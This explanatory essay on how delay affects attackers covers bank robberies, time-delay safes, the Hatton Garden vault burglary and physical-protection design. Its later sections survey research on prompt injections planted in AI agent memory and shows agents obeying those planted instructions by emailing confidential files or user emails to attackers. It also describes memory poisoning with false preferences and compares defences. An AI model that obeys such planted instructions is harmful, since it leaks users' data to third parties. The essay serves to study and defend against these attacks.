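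Mastrobuoni and Rivers had the same problem in their full estimates. To explain why people rob banks anyway, they added a fixed benefit that does not depend on how long the robbery lasts. This benefit would have to be worth at least €12,782 on average, about one and a half times the average haul per robber. They suggest it may be the rush of committing a violent act.

The records contain no direct evidence of a thrill, and much of the puzzle may come from treating the hazard as constant. If the police need a few minutes to arrive, the robber faces little danger at first and leaves as it rises. Suppose the hazard is 0.6% a minute for two minutes and 1.5% after that, as in the first table. The formula then gives a *D* of about €126,000, and the average robber's loss falls from €5,900 to about €900. A minute's wait at the moment of leaving still costs €2,045, because that figure comes from the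 robber's decision to leave, not from the estimated hazard.

If the risk of arrest per minute rises during a robbery, a long wait would be riskier than the second table suggests. Suppose someone raises the alarm at once and the police take seven to nine minutes to arrive, as is usual in large Canadian cities. A robber who leaves after four minutes is fairly safe, but if he waits another five, he is still there when the police are due.

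Without the fixed benefit, the model also makes robbers implausibly sensitive to small changes. Mastrobuoni and Rivers calculated that sentences only 2% or 3% longer would reduce the best time inside to zero for half of the robberies. In the worked example, a fall of about 4% in the haul per minute would have the same effect. They accept that a fixed benefit would make robbers harder to deter, but the records set only a lower limit on its size. The model also assumes that the robber has already decided to go in, so it can estimate how much a robber at the counter loses by waiting, but it cannot predict how many robbers a sign on the door would keep away.

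Another weak point is the assumption that a robber could always have collected more by staying. Mastrobuoni and Rivers found that hauls rose roughly in a straight line with time, but they were comparing different robberies, and robbers who found more cash may have stayed longer to collect it. They doubted that tellers ran out of cash, although 63% of the robberies were at branches with little of it. If many robbers left because the drawers were empty, their last minute of collecting was worth more than the risk, but we don't know how much more. The €2,045 would then be closer to an upper limit on the cost of a minute than an estimate of it.

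### What the banks' security devices did

Mastrobuoni and Rivers grouped time-delay devices with other security equipment, so they cannot isolate the effect of the delay. The robbed branches had an average of 5.6 types of security device, including metal detectors, alarms, cash dispensers and devices for tracing banknotes.

Each additional type of security device was associated with about 4% less cash stolen per minute. Branches also lost less when more of their devices were hidden from view, as time-delay devices were. But having more devices did not significantly raise robbers' risk of being caught inside, and it was associated with slightly fewer arrests afterwards. Mastrobuoni and Rivers concluded that the devices mainly reduced the haul. Branches with a security guard, by contrast, had both smaller hauls and about a 50% higher hazard of robbers being caught inside.

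This is some evidence against the idea that security equipment works by delaying robbers until the police come. We would expect it if most robbers refuse to wait, in which case a time-delay safe protects the money inside it but doesn't help the police catch them. The devices may also have deterred robbers from entering some branches, but a study of completed and attempted robberies cannot detect that.

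### What robbers say about time

Nugent and colleagues interviewed 110 convicted robbers in Australia. Of the 39 who had robbed a bank, 30 had decided beforehand on the longest time they would stay. Half of the 30 chose about three minutes, which was also the most common length of a bank robbery in Italy. Eleven chose two minutes or less, and four chose four or five minutes. Almost all of them would have had to stay past their limit to wait out a five-minute delay.

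By contrast, 79% of those who had robbed other places had set no time limit. Nugent and colleagues thought the difference was probably due to the alarms in banks. Twenty-four robbers said they had moved as fast as possible because of an alarm. A robber who expects the police after a certain number of minutes has reason to set a time limit, so these answers also fit a rising hazard better than a constant one.

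Robbers in London relied on speed too. Morrison and O'Donnell, in *An Analysis of the Decision-Making Practices of Armed Robbers*, studied police records of 1,134 robberies from 1990 and interviewed 88 of the robbers in prison. Two-thirds of the men had thought arrest unlikely because they expected to be gone before the police arrived. Some had chosen the rush hour so that traffic would slow the police.

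The interviewed robbers were largely right about the danger at the scene. Police arrived during only 2% of the robberies and arrested 84% of the interviewed men after they had got away. Almost half of the men said they had committed at least five other armed robberies without being convicted. A time-delay safe would have removed the main reason for their confidence if they wanted what was in it.

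Nugent and colleagues asked the robbers directly about time-delay locks, but only 34 answered. Of those, 27 said such a lock would make them less likely to rob a place, and about as many said the same of pop-up screens (26) and security guards (24). The robbers who refused to answer might have felt differently. Some said they would not discuss robberies they had no intention of committing.

Alarms alone did not seem to deter most of the robbers, because they expected to be quick. Nugent and colleagues nevertheless suggested that alarms are a major reason why time-delay locks deter, and the formula leads to the same conclusion. An alarm raises the hazard in later minutes, which matters little to a robber who leaves after two minutes, as most of those in the Nashville alarm trial evidently did. A time-delay lock makes him stay for those later minutes or give up the contents of the safe.

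The robbers Morrison and O'Donnell interviewed doubted that target hardening deters anyone. But Morrison and O'Donnell point out that men in prison for robbery are a poor sample for judging this, because security measures had deterred none of them.

### Robbers who do not weigh the risk

The model assumes that robbers compare risks and rewards, but 64% of the Australian robbers said they had not thought about being caught. One told Nugent and colleagues, "you would not do it if you thought about getting caught". Many also had little time to think, since 61% of those who robbed places other than banks did so within half an hour of deciding to, compared with 15% of the bank robbers.

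The Italian estimates may therefore be a poor guide to robberies of shops and pharmacies, where offenders seem to be more impulsive. At least seven of the 34 Australians who answered the question about time-delay locks said they would have gone ahead at once. Most of the seven said they would be robbing because they were desperate for drugs and nothing else mattered. Narcotics in a pharmacy safe would be especially attractive to them. Some might be too agitated to wait five minutes, while others might stay because they could not face leaving without the drugs. The interviews do not show which is more common.

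Threats of punishment may have even less effect on such people. Most of the London robbers said that a sentence twice as long would not have changed their plans, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which a few per cent makes the difference. They may have been boasting, but they also had reason to ignore the sentence because they did not expect to be caught. The danger of police arriving during the robbery is more immediate, and the bank robbers' deadlines suggest that many took it seriously even if they gave little thought to prison. Even someone who never considered the risk beforehand may lose his nerve once he finds the safe shut.

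### Slowing a robbery down

*Responses to the Problem of Bank Robbery*, an American police guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, recommends using robbers' impatience against them. A slow robbery can make the robber feel less safe and sometimes leads him to give up. The suggested methods include revolving doors, limits on how much a cash dispenser will release, and timed safes, which slow the robbery without any resistance from staff. Employees can also stall, but the guide warns that resistance may provoke violence and should depend on the circumstances, such as whether customers are present.

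One Canadian bank cut robberies by 65% in two years by using cash dispensers that tellers had to leave their windows to reach. The machines slowed the robbery and capped what a teller could hand over, so, as with the Victorian betting shops, it is unclear whether the delay or the cap reduced robberies. In the model, a slow dispenser lowers *y*, while a time-delay safe reduces it to zero until the door opens.

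British experience was less encouraging. Austin (1988), in *The Prevention of Robbery at Building Society Branches*, suggested that time locks might deter robbers of building societies (British savings and mortgage institutions) by keeping them there longer and so raising their risk of arrest. But when Austin interviewed staff at 41 London branches, 90% doubted that the locks protected them. They feared that a robber who couldn't tell whether they were bluffing about the lock might hurt someone. They also said that most of the cash was in the tills during the day. Austin recorded these opinions but did not measure whether branches with time locks had more injuries.

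The full version of the American guide, from the US Justice Department's COPS Office, reports that more than two-thirds of American bank robberies last three minutes or less and that police arrest 15% of bank robbers at the scene. The Italian arrest figure was about 4%, so a minute inside an American bank is probably more dangerous for a robber than one inside an Italian bank. Prompt alarms lead to more arrests, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. But some employees don't raise the alarm until the robber has left, because they fear the police will trap him inside with them. If they hold off while a safe's timer is running, the robber can wait in relative safety.

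Delay may also be least effective against the robbers who take the most. The COPS Office distinguishes lone amateurs, who are usually unarmed and pass a note to a teller, from armed groups of professionals who take over a whole branch. Takeover robberies cause ten times the average loss, and the measures that discourage amateurs may make professionals more violent. Professionals are also more likely to strike when there are few customers and to order staff not to trigger the alarm, and they have much less reason to hurry if they can keep the police from finding out.

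## The 2015 Hatton Garden burglary, where the thieves had time

Over the Easter weekend of 2015, six men, most of them 60 or older, spent two nights breaking into a safe-deposit vault in Hatton Garden, London's jewellery district. An alarm went off on the first night, but the police decided not to come. The vault delayed the men for far longer than any time-delay safe delays a robber, yet they still took gold, jewellery and cash worth almost £14 million.

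### Two nights in the building

The vault was in the basement of an office building and had 996 boxes, of which local jewellers rented about half. According to the judge's account of the case, *Sentencing remarks of HHJ Kinch* (Kinch, 2016), the security staff left at about 6 p.m. and nobody guarded the building at night. The burglars had planned for months. They seem to have had keys to the outer doors and detailed knowledge of the security systems.

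| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 2 April, about 9.20 p.m. | The burglars enter the building |
| Friday 3 April, 12.21 a.m. | An alarm company calls the police, who send nobody |
| Friday 3 April, about 8 a.m. | The burglars leave with nothing |
| Saturday 4 April, evening | They return with new equipment |
| Sunday 5 April, before 7 a.m. | They drive away with the haul |
| Tuesday 7 April | Returning security guards discover the burglary |
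| 19 May | Police make the first arrests |

On the first night the burglars made a hole in the vault wall, but their equipment could not shift the heavy cabinets behind it. They left little trace outside the vault, so nobody noticed. Brian Reader, one of the ringleaders, gave up and did not return. On Saturday two of the others bought replacement equipment. Carl Wood came back with the group that night but left when he learned that somebody had locked a fire-escape door since their first visit. The other four got into the vault and broke open 73 boxes, 44 of which were in use.

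The alarm could have ended the burglary on the first night. The burglars had brought equipment to cut the alarm wires, but a signal still reached the monitoring company, which called the Metropolitan Police. Allen (2015) reported in *MPS admits it did not respond to Hatton Garden intruder alarm* that the police graded the call as needing no response. The burglars stayed in the building for nearly eight more hours.

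Commander Peter Spindler later admitted that the force had not followed its procedures for calls from alarm companies and that officers probably should have gone. But he said a security officer did go, and saw an eight-storey building that looked secure, with no alarm sounding. He told Allen (2015), in *'Systems failure' in Hatton Garden raid*, that police officers would have seen the same. Spindler had an interest in playing down his force's mistake, but he was probably right that officers looking from the street would have missed the burglars in the basement. According to The Independent, one of the vault's customers claimed to have been told that the guard did not search inside because he wasn't paid enough. This second-hand account would explain why the guard's visit achieved nothing.

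More than six weeks after the burglary, 200 officers searched 12 premises and arrested seven suspects, according to DW's *Arrests after London gem heist* (2015). In March 2016 Kinch sentenced three ringleaders to seven years each. William Lincoln, who had arranged storage for some of the jewellery, also got seven years, and Wood got six. Later that month, Reader got six years and three months. Michael Seed, whom the others called Basil, stayed free until 2018 and then got ten years. By the 2016 sentencing, the police had recovered at most a third of the stolen property by value. Kinch later ordered four of the men to repay £27.5m between them or serve another seven years each, according to STV News' *Hatton Garden ringleaders ordered to pay back £27.5m*.

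### Delay after detection

Engineers who design the protection of nuclear sites treat an attack as a race between the intruder and the guards. Aragon (2013), in *Physical Protection System Design*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gives the condition for the guards to win. They must need less time to respond than the intruder still needs to finish when a sensor first detects him. In symbols,

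R < T − d

where *T* is the total time the attack takes, *d* is the time that has passed when the alarm goes off, and *R* is the time the guards need to check the alarm, travel and stop the intruder. Delay counts only if it comes after *d*. The IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems*, published by the UN's nuclear agency, makes the same point: a barrier that an intruder passes before anyone detects him does not help the response.

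Suppose a burglar needs 5 minutes to get from a building's outer door to its vault, 30 minutes to get through the vault wall, and 10 minutes to fill his bags and leave. Guards reach him 20 minutes after an alarm. The owner can put a sensor on the outer door or inside the vault.

| | Sensor on the outer door | Sensor inside the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Time the burglar still needs at the alarm | 45 minutes | 10 minutes |
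| The same, with a wall that takes 3 hours | 195 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Result when guards need 20 minutes | They catch him | They arrive 10 minutes late |

If the only sensor is inside the vault, a thicker wall is a waste of money. It delays the burglar by another two and a half hours, but the guards don't know he is there. With the original wall, they need an alarm within the first 25 minutes. The "critical detection point" is Aragon's term for the last point on the burglar's route where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond.

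Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010) therefore recommends putting detection towards the perimeter and delay near the target. But expensive sensors along a fence gain the guards very little time, because an intruder can climb a fence in a few seconds and cross 400 feet of open ground in less than a minute, according to *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook. A vibration sensor on the vault wall would be a better purchase, because it should go off before the burglar has used up most of the delay.

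Early detection also fails if the barriers are weak or the guards are slow. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military design manual, gives an example in which an intruder takes 8 minutes and 39 seconds to climb a fence, break through two doors and complete his work. In the example, guards take 11 minutes to respond, so they would miss him even if a sensor on the fence detected him at once.

The time available also depends on what the guards have to prevent. For a theft, it includes the time the thief needs to get out, since they can still catch him with the goods. They have to stop a saboteur before he reaches his target, because he has done the damage once he gets there.

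When a clerk enters the silent alarm code on a time-delay safe, the whole delay comes after the alarm and gives responders time to arrive. The delay gave them no such time at the Parkdale betting shop, because the alarm was off.

At Hatton Garden, there was plenty of time to respond after the alarm. The burglars drove away with the haul about 54 hours after the alarm company's call, though they spent a day and a half of that time elsewhere. Even if police had taken seven hours to arrive, they could have caught the burglars in the building on the first night. A stronger vault would not have corrected the mistake in the response to the alarm.

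It is also debatable whether anyone had detected the burglary. Under the IAEA's definition, a sensor only begins detection, which is complete when someone has assessed the alarm and found that its cause is malicious. Nobody did that until Tuesday. False alarms make this failure more likely, because responders learn that alarms usually mean nothing. In 2024, thieves stole more than $20 million from a GardaWorld security depot in Los Angeles. Responders had dismissed an alarm that night as false, after more than a dozen similar calls from the site in the previous year.

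### What a burglary rating promises

Manufacturers often rate safes and vaults in minutes, which can make them sound more protective than they are. UL Standards & Engagement's *Burglary Resistant Vault Doors and Modular Panels*, an American standard, rates a vault by the "net working time" that testers need to get in with mechanical and electric tools and cutting torches. Its lowest class represents 15 minutes and its highest two hours. Safes have similar ratings. The door of a TL-15 safe must withstand two skilled testers for 15 minutes, and American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* explains that the clock runs only while they are using their tools.

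These ratings assume that the safe or vault has an alarm. *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), from ESSA, a European association for the security industry, explains that buyers should choose a rating according to how soon the alarm will bring someone. A 15-minute safe makes sense if guards arrive in ten minutes. If nobody comes, the rating is only an estimate of how much work the burglar has to do.

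The time measured in a laboratory test is usually a low estimate of how long a vault would hold burglars. According to ESSA, testers are typically several times faster than real burglars, because they practise regularly, study the drawings and can try more than once. But even if burglars were five times slower than the testers, a two-hour vault would hold them for only ten hours, roughly the length of the first night at Hatton Garden. The holiday weekend, from 6 p.m. on the Thursday to 8 a.m. on the Tuesday, lasted 110 hours.

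Burglars whom nobody is chasing can also spread the work out. The trip to buy new equipment barely set the Hatton Garden burglars back, because they could stop on Friday morning and carry on from the same point on Saturday night. A laboratory test would not have counted the trip as working time.

How long a break-in takes also depends on how much of it the intruder has to hide. NAVFAC, the US Navy's engineering command, lists a class of government vault door that is rated for 10 minutes against forced entry, 30 minutes against covert entry and 20 hours against surreptitious entry, which is meant to leave no trace. A spy who wants to copy documents without anyone knowing needs the 20 hours, while a burglar who expects nobody to see the damage before Tuesday can use force.

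The main European standard for safes and vaults, EN 1143-1, rates them in resistance units instead of minutes. Testers calculate the score from the time an attack takes, a risk factor for each tool, and a value for the effort of using the tool and carrying it to the site. This is more realistic than measuring time alone, since a minute with a loud, heavy machine is normally more dangerous for a burglar than a minute with a screwdriver. But that difference depends on somebody being near enough to notice. The Hatton Garden burglars wheeled their equipment into an empty building in bins, so the weight and noise of their tools probably put them at much less risk than the standard's scoring implies.

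### Why hours of obstruction did not stop them

A robber at a counter has witnesses and may have police on the way, so waiting a minute is about as bad for him as losing what he could take from the tills in another minute. The burglars had no witnesses, and many nearby businesses were closed for the holiday. John Collins, another ringleader, acted as lookout on both nights. If the burglars had faced the average risk of arrest inside an Italian bank, 0.9% a minute, the police would have caught them during a ten-hour stay more than 99% of the time. They must have thought their risk was far lower.

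After the first night they had reason to think it was lower still. They had spent almost eleven hours in the building, and by Saturday they could see no sign that anyone had found the hole. They also checked the area before they went back in. Attackers who fail without provoking a response can therefore infer that it may be safe to try again.

The obstacles put off some of the group. Reader left after the equipment failed, which suggests that added effort can deter even an experienced burglar, although he may also have worried about the risk of a second visit. Wood was willing to return after the first night's failure, but he left because of the locked door, even though the others still got in. To him, it meant that someone had been there and that there might be danger inside. This small sign of possible discovery affected Wood more than the vault wall had, and Kinch concluded that he left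 out of self-preservation.

Time also seems to have limited the haul. The burglars had to leave before anyone arrived on Sunday morning, and they opened only 73 of the 996 boxes. They may instead have stopped because they were tired or could carry no more, since they struggled to drag the haul up to the street. But thieves who drilled into a savings bank vault in Gelsenkirchen, Germany, over a weekend in December 2025 opened more than 3,000 boxes, so the failed first night in London may have saved many jewellers' stock.

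The delay also helped detectives. Before going in on the second night, the burglars drove past in Collins's distinctive Mercedes, and a camera in a nearby street recorded it. Kinch called this a major mistake that gave the police an important clue. If the equipment had worked on Friday, the burglars would not have made that trip. A longer attack can leave more evidence even when nobody is watching. But that evidence helps only if someone investigates afterwards, and here the police recovered only part of the property.

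### The limits of one famous burglary

The Hatton Garden burglary shows that many hours of obstruction will not always deter burglars. The case is famous because the thieves got in, so it is not evidence of how often such a vault deters burglars.

The case also doesn't prove that these men persisted because the risk was low. The prize was very large, and several of them had long criminal careers. One of the ringleaders, Terence Perkins, had received a 22-year sentence in 1985 for an armed robbery of nearly £6 million. Men like him might have accepted a risk that would have deterred most burglars. Wood's departure is some evidence that the risk mattered, but he had a smaller part in the plan and may have been more nervous than the others.

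A vault that nobody has attacked is no better as evidence. The IAEA warns against treating a lack of attacks as proof of deterrence, since there may have been nobody to deter. Researchers would need records from many similar vaults, including attempts that burglars abandoned, to find out how much an alarm response adds to a strong wall. The first night at Hatton Garden would have been an abandoned attempt if the whole group had quit, as Reader did.

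## Planted instructions that wait inside AI agents

The Hatton Garden burglars had to be in the building while they worked. An attacker who plants an instruction in material that an AI agent will read may not need to do anything else. The instruction may take effect weeks later, in a task unrelated to that material.

### How an instruction gets into an agent and stays there

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that acts through tools, keeps track of earlier exchanges and plans a series of actions. A simple example is an email assistant that reads the user's inbox, searches shared files and sends replies.

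The language model receives the user's request and the outside material together, as text. Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or document, and the agent follows them as if they had come from the user. The attacker needs no password and no access to the agent itself.

Many agents also keep a memory that outlasts a session (a single conversation or task). *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent writes to its memory after each session and reads from it before the next. If the agent saves injected text, that text becomes a planted instruction that the agent can retrieve in later sessions, even though the attacker inserted it only once.

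*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) gives an invented example. On a Monday, a member of a group chat asks Alice's agent to install a news feature. Three weeks later, Alice asks the agent for a tax summary, and the agent also forwards her last fifty emails to an address she has never seen. The group member has not contacted the agent since that Monday.

A company can put a hold on an agent's actions, so that each one waits for a set time after the agent requests it. Under a 24-hour hold, an email that the agent tries to send at 10 a.m. on Tuesday goes out at 10 a.m. on Wednesday unless someone cancels it.

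### Experiments on planted instructions

Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, did 5,040 runs on nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. The attacker could place one or two documents in a collection that the agent searched, but could not directly change the agent's prompts, tools or memory, and did not observe the runs. The attacker was trying to make the agent email them a confidential document in a later session.

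Half of the runs were attacks, and each attack had four sessions. The agent read and saved the planted instruction in the first session, did unrelated tasks in the next two, and was asked to draft a status email in the last. Leong wiped the conversation between sessions. The agent stored the instruction in all 2,520 attack runs, and with no defence in place it emailed the attacker in 319 of 360 runs (89%).

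Leong chose models that had already proved vulnerable, so this is not an estimate for agents in general. The collection held only three documents, two of them malicious, so the agent was almost certain to come across the attack. Leong also used a setting that makes a model's output almost repeatable, and nearly every group of 40 runs ended with either 40 successes or none. The experiment therefore shows how nine models behaved under seven conditions, which is much less evidence than 5,040 independent trials would provide.

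In October 2026 Leong tested 29 hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly with ten runs each. Seven emailed the attacker in at least nine runs out of ten, eleven did so less often, and eleven never did. Newer versions were not reliably safer. GPT-5 sent the email in one run of ten, and GPT-5.1 sent it in all ten. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not store the instruction, or stored a warning about it.

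Three of the models that never emailed the attacker (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5) had usually stored the attacker's address. Leong then changed the last request so that it supplied the content of the update and asked the agent to send it as well as draft it. With this change, GPT-5.4 emailed the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 and Haiku 4.5 in 6. A planted instruction that seems harmless may therefore still take effect when the agent is given a suitable task.

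*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared planted attacks with immediate ones in 1,896 cases, using seven models and simulated tools. The attacker controlled something a tool returned, such as a web page. Some attacks planted a command, and others planted a false fact, such as the wrong product number, which the agent later used in a task the user wanted done. The table gives the average success rates. A skill is a saved procedure that the agent reuses for similar tasks.

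| What the attacker planted | Immediate attack | Kept in the conversation | Kept in memory | Kept as a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| A command to get missing details from the user first | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Delayed attacks were far more successful than immediate ones. One likely reason is that the later request contains no new suspicious material that might alert the agent or its defences. But Li and colleagues wrote a separate template for each kind of storage, so the attacks differed in wording as well as timing. They also tested planted attacks in OpenCode, a working agent program with real file and database tools. Two models each did 150 tasks, and the attacks succeeded in 40.0% of tasks for one model and 39.3% for the other.

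A benchmark for attacks that cross sessions appeared in February 2026, although Chu found none in a review of 116 papers published up to April of that year. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. One of their five types of attack was memory poisoning, in which the attacker hides false user preferences in emails, code or product pages. When the user later makes a request that the agent would normally refuse, the stored preferences give it a reason to go ahead.

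Across six models, the success rate of memory poisoning ranged from 34.6% with Llama-3.1 to 67.3% with Gemini-3. Claude-4.5 resisted every attack that spread an injected task over several steps of a single job, but memory poisoning worked on it in 38.8% of cases. A model's resistance to ordinary prompt injection is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to memory poisoning.

Even a short delay can help an attacker. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 known attacks, keeping the attacker's goal the same, so that the agent made several reasonable tool calls before it did anything wrong. The success rate rose from 8.3% to 54.2% against one defence, and it also rose against the two others tested. The rewriting also made the attacks less conspicuous, so the delay alone may not explain the rise.

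Security warnings do not reliably stop a model from following planted instructions. Maloyan and Namiot gave one unnamed model a real agent's standard security warning, along with a stored note containing an attacker's address. In 19 of 20 trials, when the user asked for a task related to the note, the model set up a recurring job that would report to the attacker. A two-stage version of the attack succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories about a user, and that prompt-based defences gave inconsistent protection.

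### What waiting costs the attacker

By the Italian averages, each idle minute in a bank costs a robber about €2,000, because the police may arrive. Someone who has planted an instruction in an AI agent does not have to wait at the scene, where he could be arrested or seen by witnesses, and he can spend the time planting instructions in other agents. Police may later trace him through the address that receives the stolen data, but that risk comes from the theft and does not grow with the wait.

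A planted instruction can become useless over time, however. The user may notice it, someone may clean the agent's memory, or the memory system may delete old entries automatically. The company may also replace the model with one that ignores the instruction, although an update can make things worse, as the results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 suggest. Leong did not show that an instruction stored by one model would work on another.

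The experiments measured waiting in sessions and requests instead of days, so we cannot tell from them how quickly planted instructions stop working in real use. Li and colleagues tested false facts over up to 20 requests. Success fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when the fact was in the conversation, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% when it was in a skill.

Waiting also gives the attacker more chances. When the model Qwen3.5-Plus had stored a planted command in memory, the attack succeeded at the first opportunity in 41.0% of cases. Li and colleagues then tested the failed cases with another suitable request in a new session, with no further contact from the attacker, and the total success rate rose to 85.6%. The second chance barely raised the success rate for commands stored as skills.

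There is thus a race between a suitable request and whatever might spoil the instruction. If suitable requests arrive at random at an average rate of *a* a day, and spoiling events at a rate of *s* a day, the chance that the instruction takes effect first is

a / (a + s)

If a suitable request comes once every 20 days on average and a spoiling event once every 100 days, the instruction has an 83% chance of taking effect. If the memory system also deletes every entry after a week, the chance falls to about 29%. These rates are invented, but they show that expiry can remove many planted instructions before a suitable request arrives.

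Expiry deletes useful memories along with harmful ones, and the agent may store the instruction again if the original document is still in the document collection. In 1,480 of Leong's 2,520 attack runs, the agent searched the collection again during the two unrelated sessions.

An attacker loses little by waiting, even if the planted instruction might stop working in the meantime. If he expects to gain €10,000 from it and runs a 1% risk of losing it each day, waiting costs him about €100 a day. He can offset that by planting the same instruction in more agents. Waiting is riskier for an attacker using stolen credentials, because the owner may cancel them.

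### One email and a 24-hour hold

Suppose an agent stores a planted instruction on 1 June. At 10 a.m. on 22 June, the user asks it to email a project update to a colleague. The agent writes the update, attaches a confidential file and adds the attacker's address as a second recipient. The company holds all of the agent's outgoing email for 24 hours.

If nobody looks at the queue, the email leaves at 10 a.m. on 23 June. The attacker has waited 22 days instead of 21, and the extra day hurts him only if the file has become less valuable overnight. The colleague also gets the update a day late. Cleaning the agent's memory during the hold would not stop the email, because it is already in the queue with the attacker's address on it. A hold of an hour or a week would have the same result.

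Suppose a security officer checks the queue every evening. She can see the recipients, the attachment and the user's request, which named only the colleague. She can also see from a record that the second address came from a document by an unknown author. She asks the user, who does not recognise the address. She cancels the email, deletes the stored instruction and the document, and looks for other actions they may have influenced.

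The officer can do this because she has the right information as well as enough time. If she saw only the email, she might think the second address was legitimate, since the malicious document in Leong's experiment was disguised as company policy. As with the vault alarm in Hatton Garden, delay helps only if someone recognises the attack in time to stop it.

The chance that a hold stops the email is the chance that someone reviews it before release, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer recognises the problem. Suppose the officer checks held emails once a day and recognises 80% of such emails, and the agent is equally likely to send them at any hour. A 24-hour hold then stops 80% of them. A six-hour hold stops only 20%, because three quarters of the emails leave before she looks. A 48-hour hold would stop more than 80% only if she noticed on the second look something she had missed on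 the first.

A language model could do the review in much less time. Leong asked three leading models to judge the malicious document on its own, and each flagged it in all 50 trials. None of them raised a false alarm in 50 trials with harmless documents, though these came from a set of only ten. A much smaller model missed the malicious document in all 120 of its decisions. The leading models judged the same malicious document each time, so these results don't show how well they would recognise other attacks or suspicious outgoing emails. If an automated reviewer is good enough, the hold only needs to last as long as the review.

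The hold begins when the agent requests the action, so it lasts the same 24 hours whether the instruction was planted a day or a year earlier. Waiting for that request doesn't wear the attacker down either, because he doesn't have to stand at a counter as a robber would. The instruction's age could matter indirectly if the company had already deleted its record of where the address came from, because the reviewer would then know less.

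### Defences that do not depend on time

Leong tested six defences on the nine models. Two defences screened the user's request, which never contained the malicious text. Two others screened the retrieved documents using a simple classifier and a small language model, and flagged nothing. Adding security rules to the agent's standing instructions did not protect any of the seven models whose results Leong could reproduce.

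The sixth defence removed the agent's memory-recall tool and stopped every attack on those seven models. But Leong found that three other models often read the malicious document again and emailed the attacker, in 13, 22 and 39 of 40 runs. Removing the tool also makes the agent less useful. In a smaller test, Leong kept the tool but removed any email address that the user had not mentioned in the current message. This worked on all three models tested, though Leong warns that an attacker could disguise the address.

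A more general approach is to check where a value came from before the agent uses it. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, apply this to the details that can make an action harmful, such as the recipient of an email or the account that receives a payment:

1. Before the task begins, a language model reads the user's request and trusted account information, but no outside material. It sets a rule for each sensitive detail, for example that the recipient must appear in the request.
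2. While the agent works, software labels each piece of content with its source. It relies on evidence that an attacker cannot forge, such as a verified sender's address.
3. Before the agent acts, a fixed program checks that the exact value appears in a source that the rule accepts. If it does not, the program blocks the action.

In the email example, the user never mentioned the second address or pointed the agent to the document that contained it. The program should therefore block the email immediately, without a hold or a reviewer.

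*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether an action depends on outside instructions. The system removes the suspicious parts of the outside material, then has the agent propose its next step again without carrying it out. If the agent no longer proposes the same action, the system treats the removed text as the likely cause and continues the task from the cleaned material.

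The table compares the measured results. The attacks and models differ from row to row, so it does not rank the defences.

| Defence | Attacks tested | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the recall tool (Leong) | Planted instructions, seven models | 99.6% | 0% |
| Removing unfamiliar addresses from memories (Leong) | Planted instructions, three models | 100% | 0% |
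| Monitoring tool results and blocking unsafe writes to memory and skills (Li and colleagues) | Planted commands and false facts, four models | 31.8% | 16.4% |
| Checking the origin of values (Ma and colleagues) | AgentLAB attacks staged over several steps, three models | 28.7% to 71.0% | 0.0% |
| Repeating the next step (Zhang and colleagues) | Attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, three models | 26.2% to 38.9% | 0% |

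Ma and colleagues also tested four models on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with 560 attack cases for each model. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of the attacks succeeded, and an automated attacker that kept rewording its text to beat the defence gained almost nothing. Ma and colleagues explain that spreading an attack over several steps changes when the agent reads the malicious text, but not where the attacker's address came from.

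The same reasoning should apply to an instruction that waits for weeks, as long as the agent's memory preserves the label. If the memory system saves the attacker's address as a user preference, and the checker trusts those preferences, the checker will accept it. Ma and colleagues used AgentLAB's staged attacks but not its memory-poisoning cases, so their results do not show whether the reasoning holds for instructions stored in memory.

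Checking origins also makes an agent less useful. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of ordinary tasks with the defence and 46.7% without it. In one case the agent could not pay an electricity bill because the account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have altered. Zhang and colleagues' system interfered with fewer harmless tasks, between 2% and 5%, but it has to run the model several times to check a step.

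An attack can still succeed if the harm is not in a value that the program checks. Ma and colleagues found 51 such attacks across two benchmarks. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, and in 21 it was in content sent to a legitimate destination, such as a phishing link in a message to the right colleague. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive choice to untrusted material.

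Maloyan and Namiot designed an origin check for instructions that persist. Its origin labels stay with text when the agent summarises, stores and later recalls it. If anything untrusted has contributed to an action, the system blocks it unless the owner approves it on a separate device that the agent cannot control. Each approval covers only that exact action and works once. They proved that the design is sound if seven assumptions about the surrounding software hold, and they built part of it. They have not yet measured how well it stops attacks. They plan to test it with at least 200 runs per condition, with 50 harmless exchanges between planting the instruction and the attack.

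## The 2025 theft of access tokens from the Drift chat agent

In August 2025, attackers used access tokens they had stolen from Drift to copy records from hundreds of companies. Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. An access token is a digital key that lets one program use data in another without a password. Drift had tokens for its customers' accounts with Salesforce, where companies keep client details and support requests, and with some other services. The attackers did not manipulate Drift's language model, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they tried.

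### From the first intrusion to the revocation

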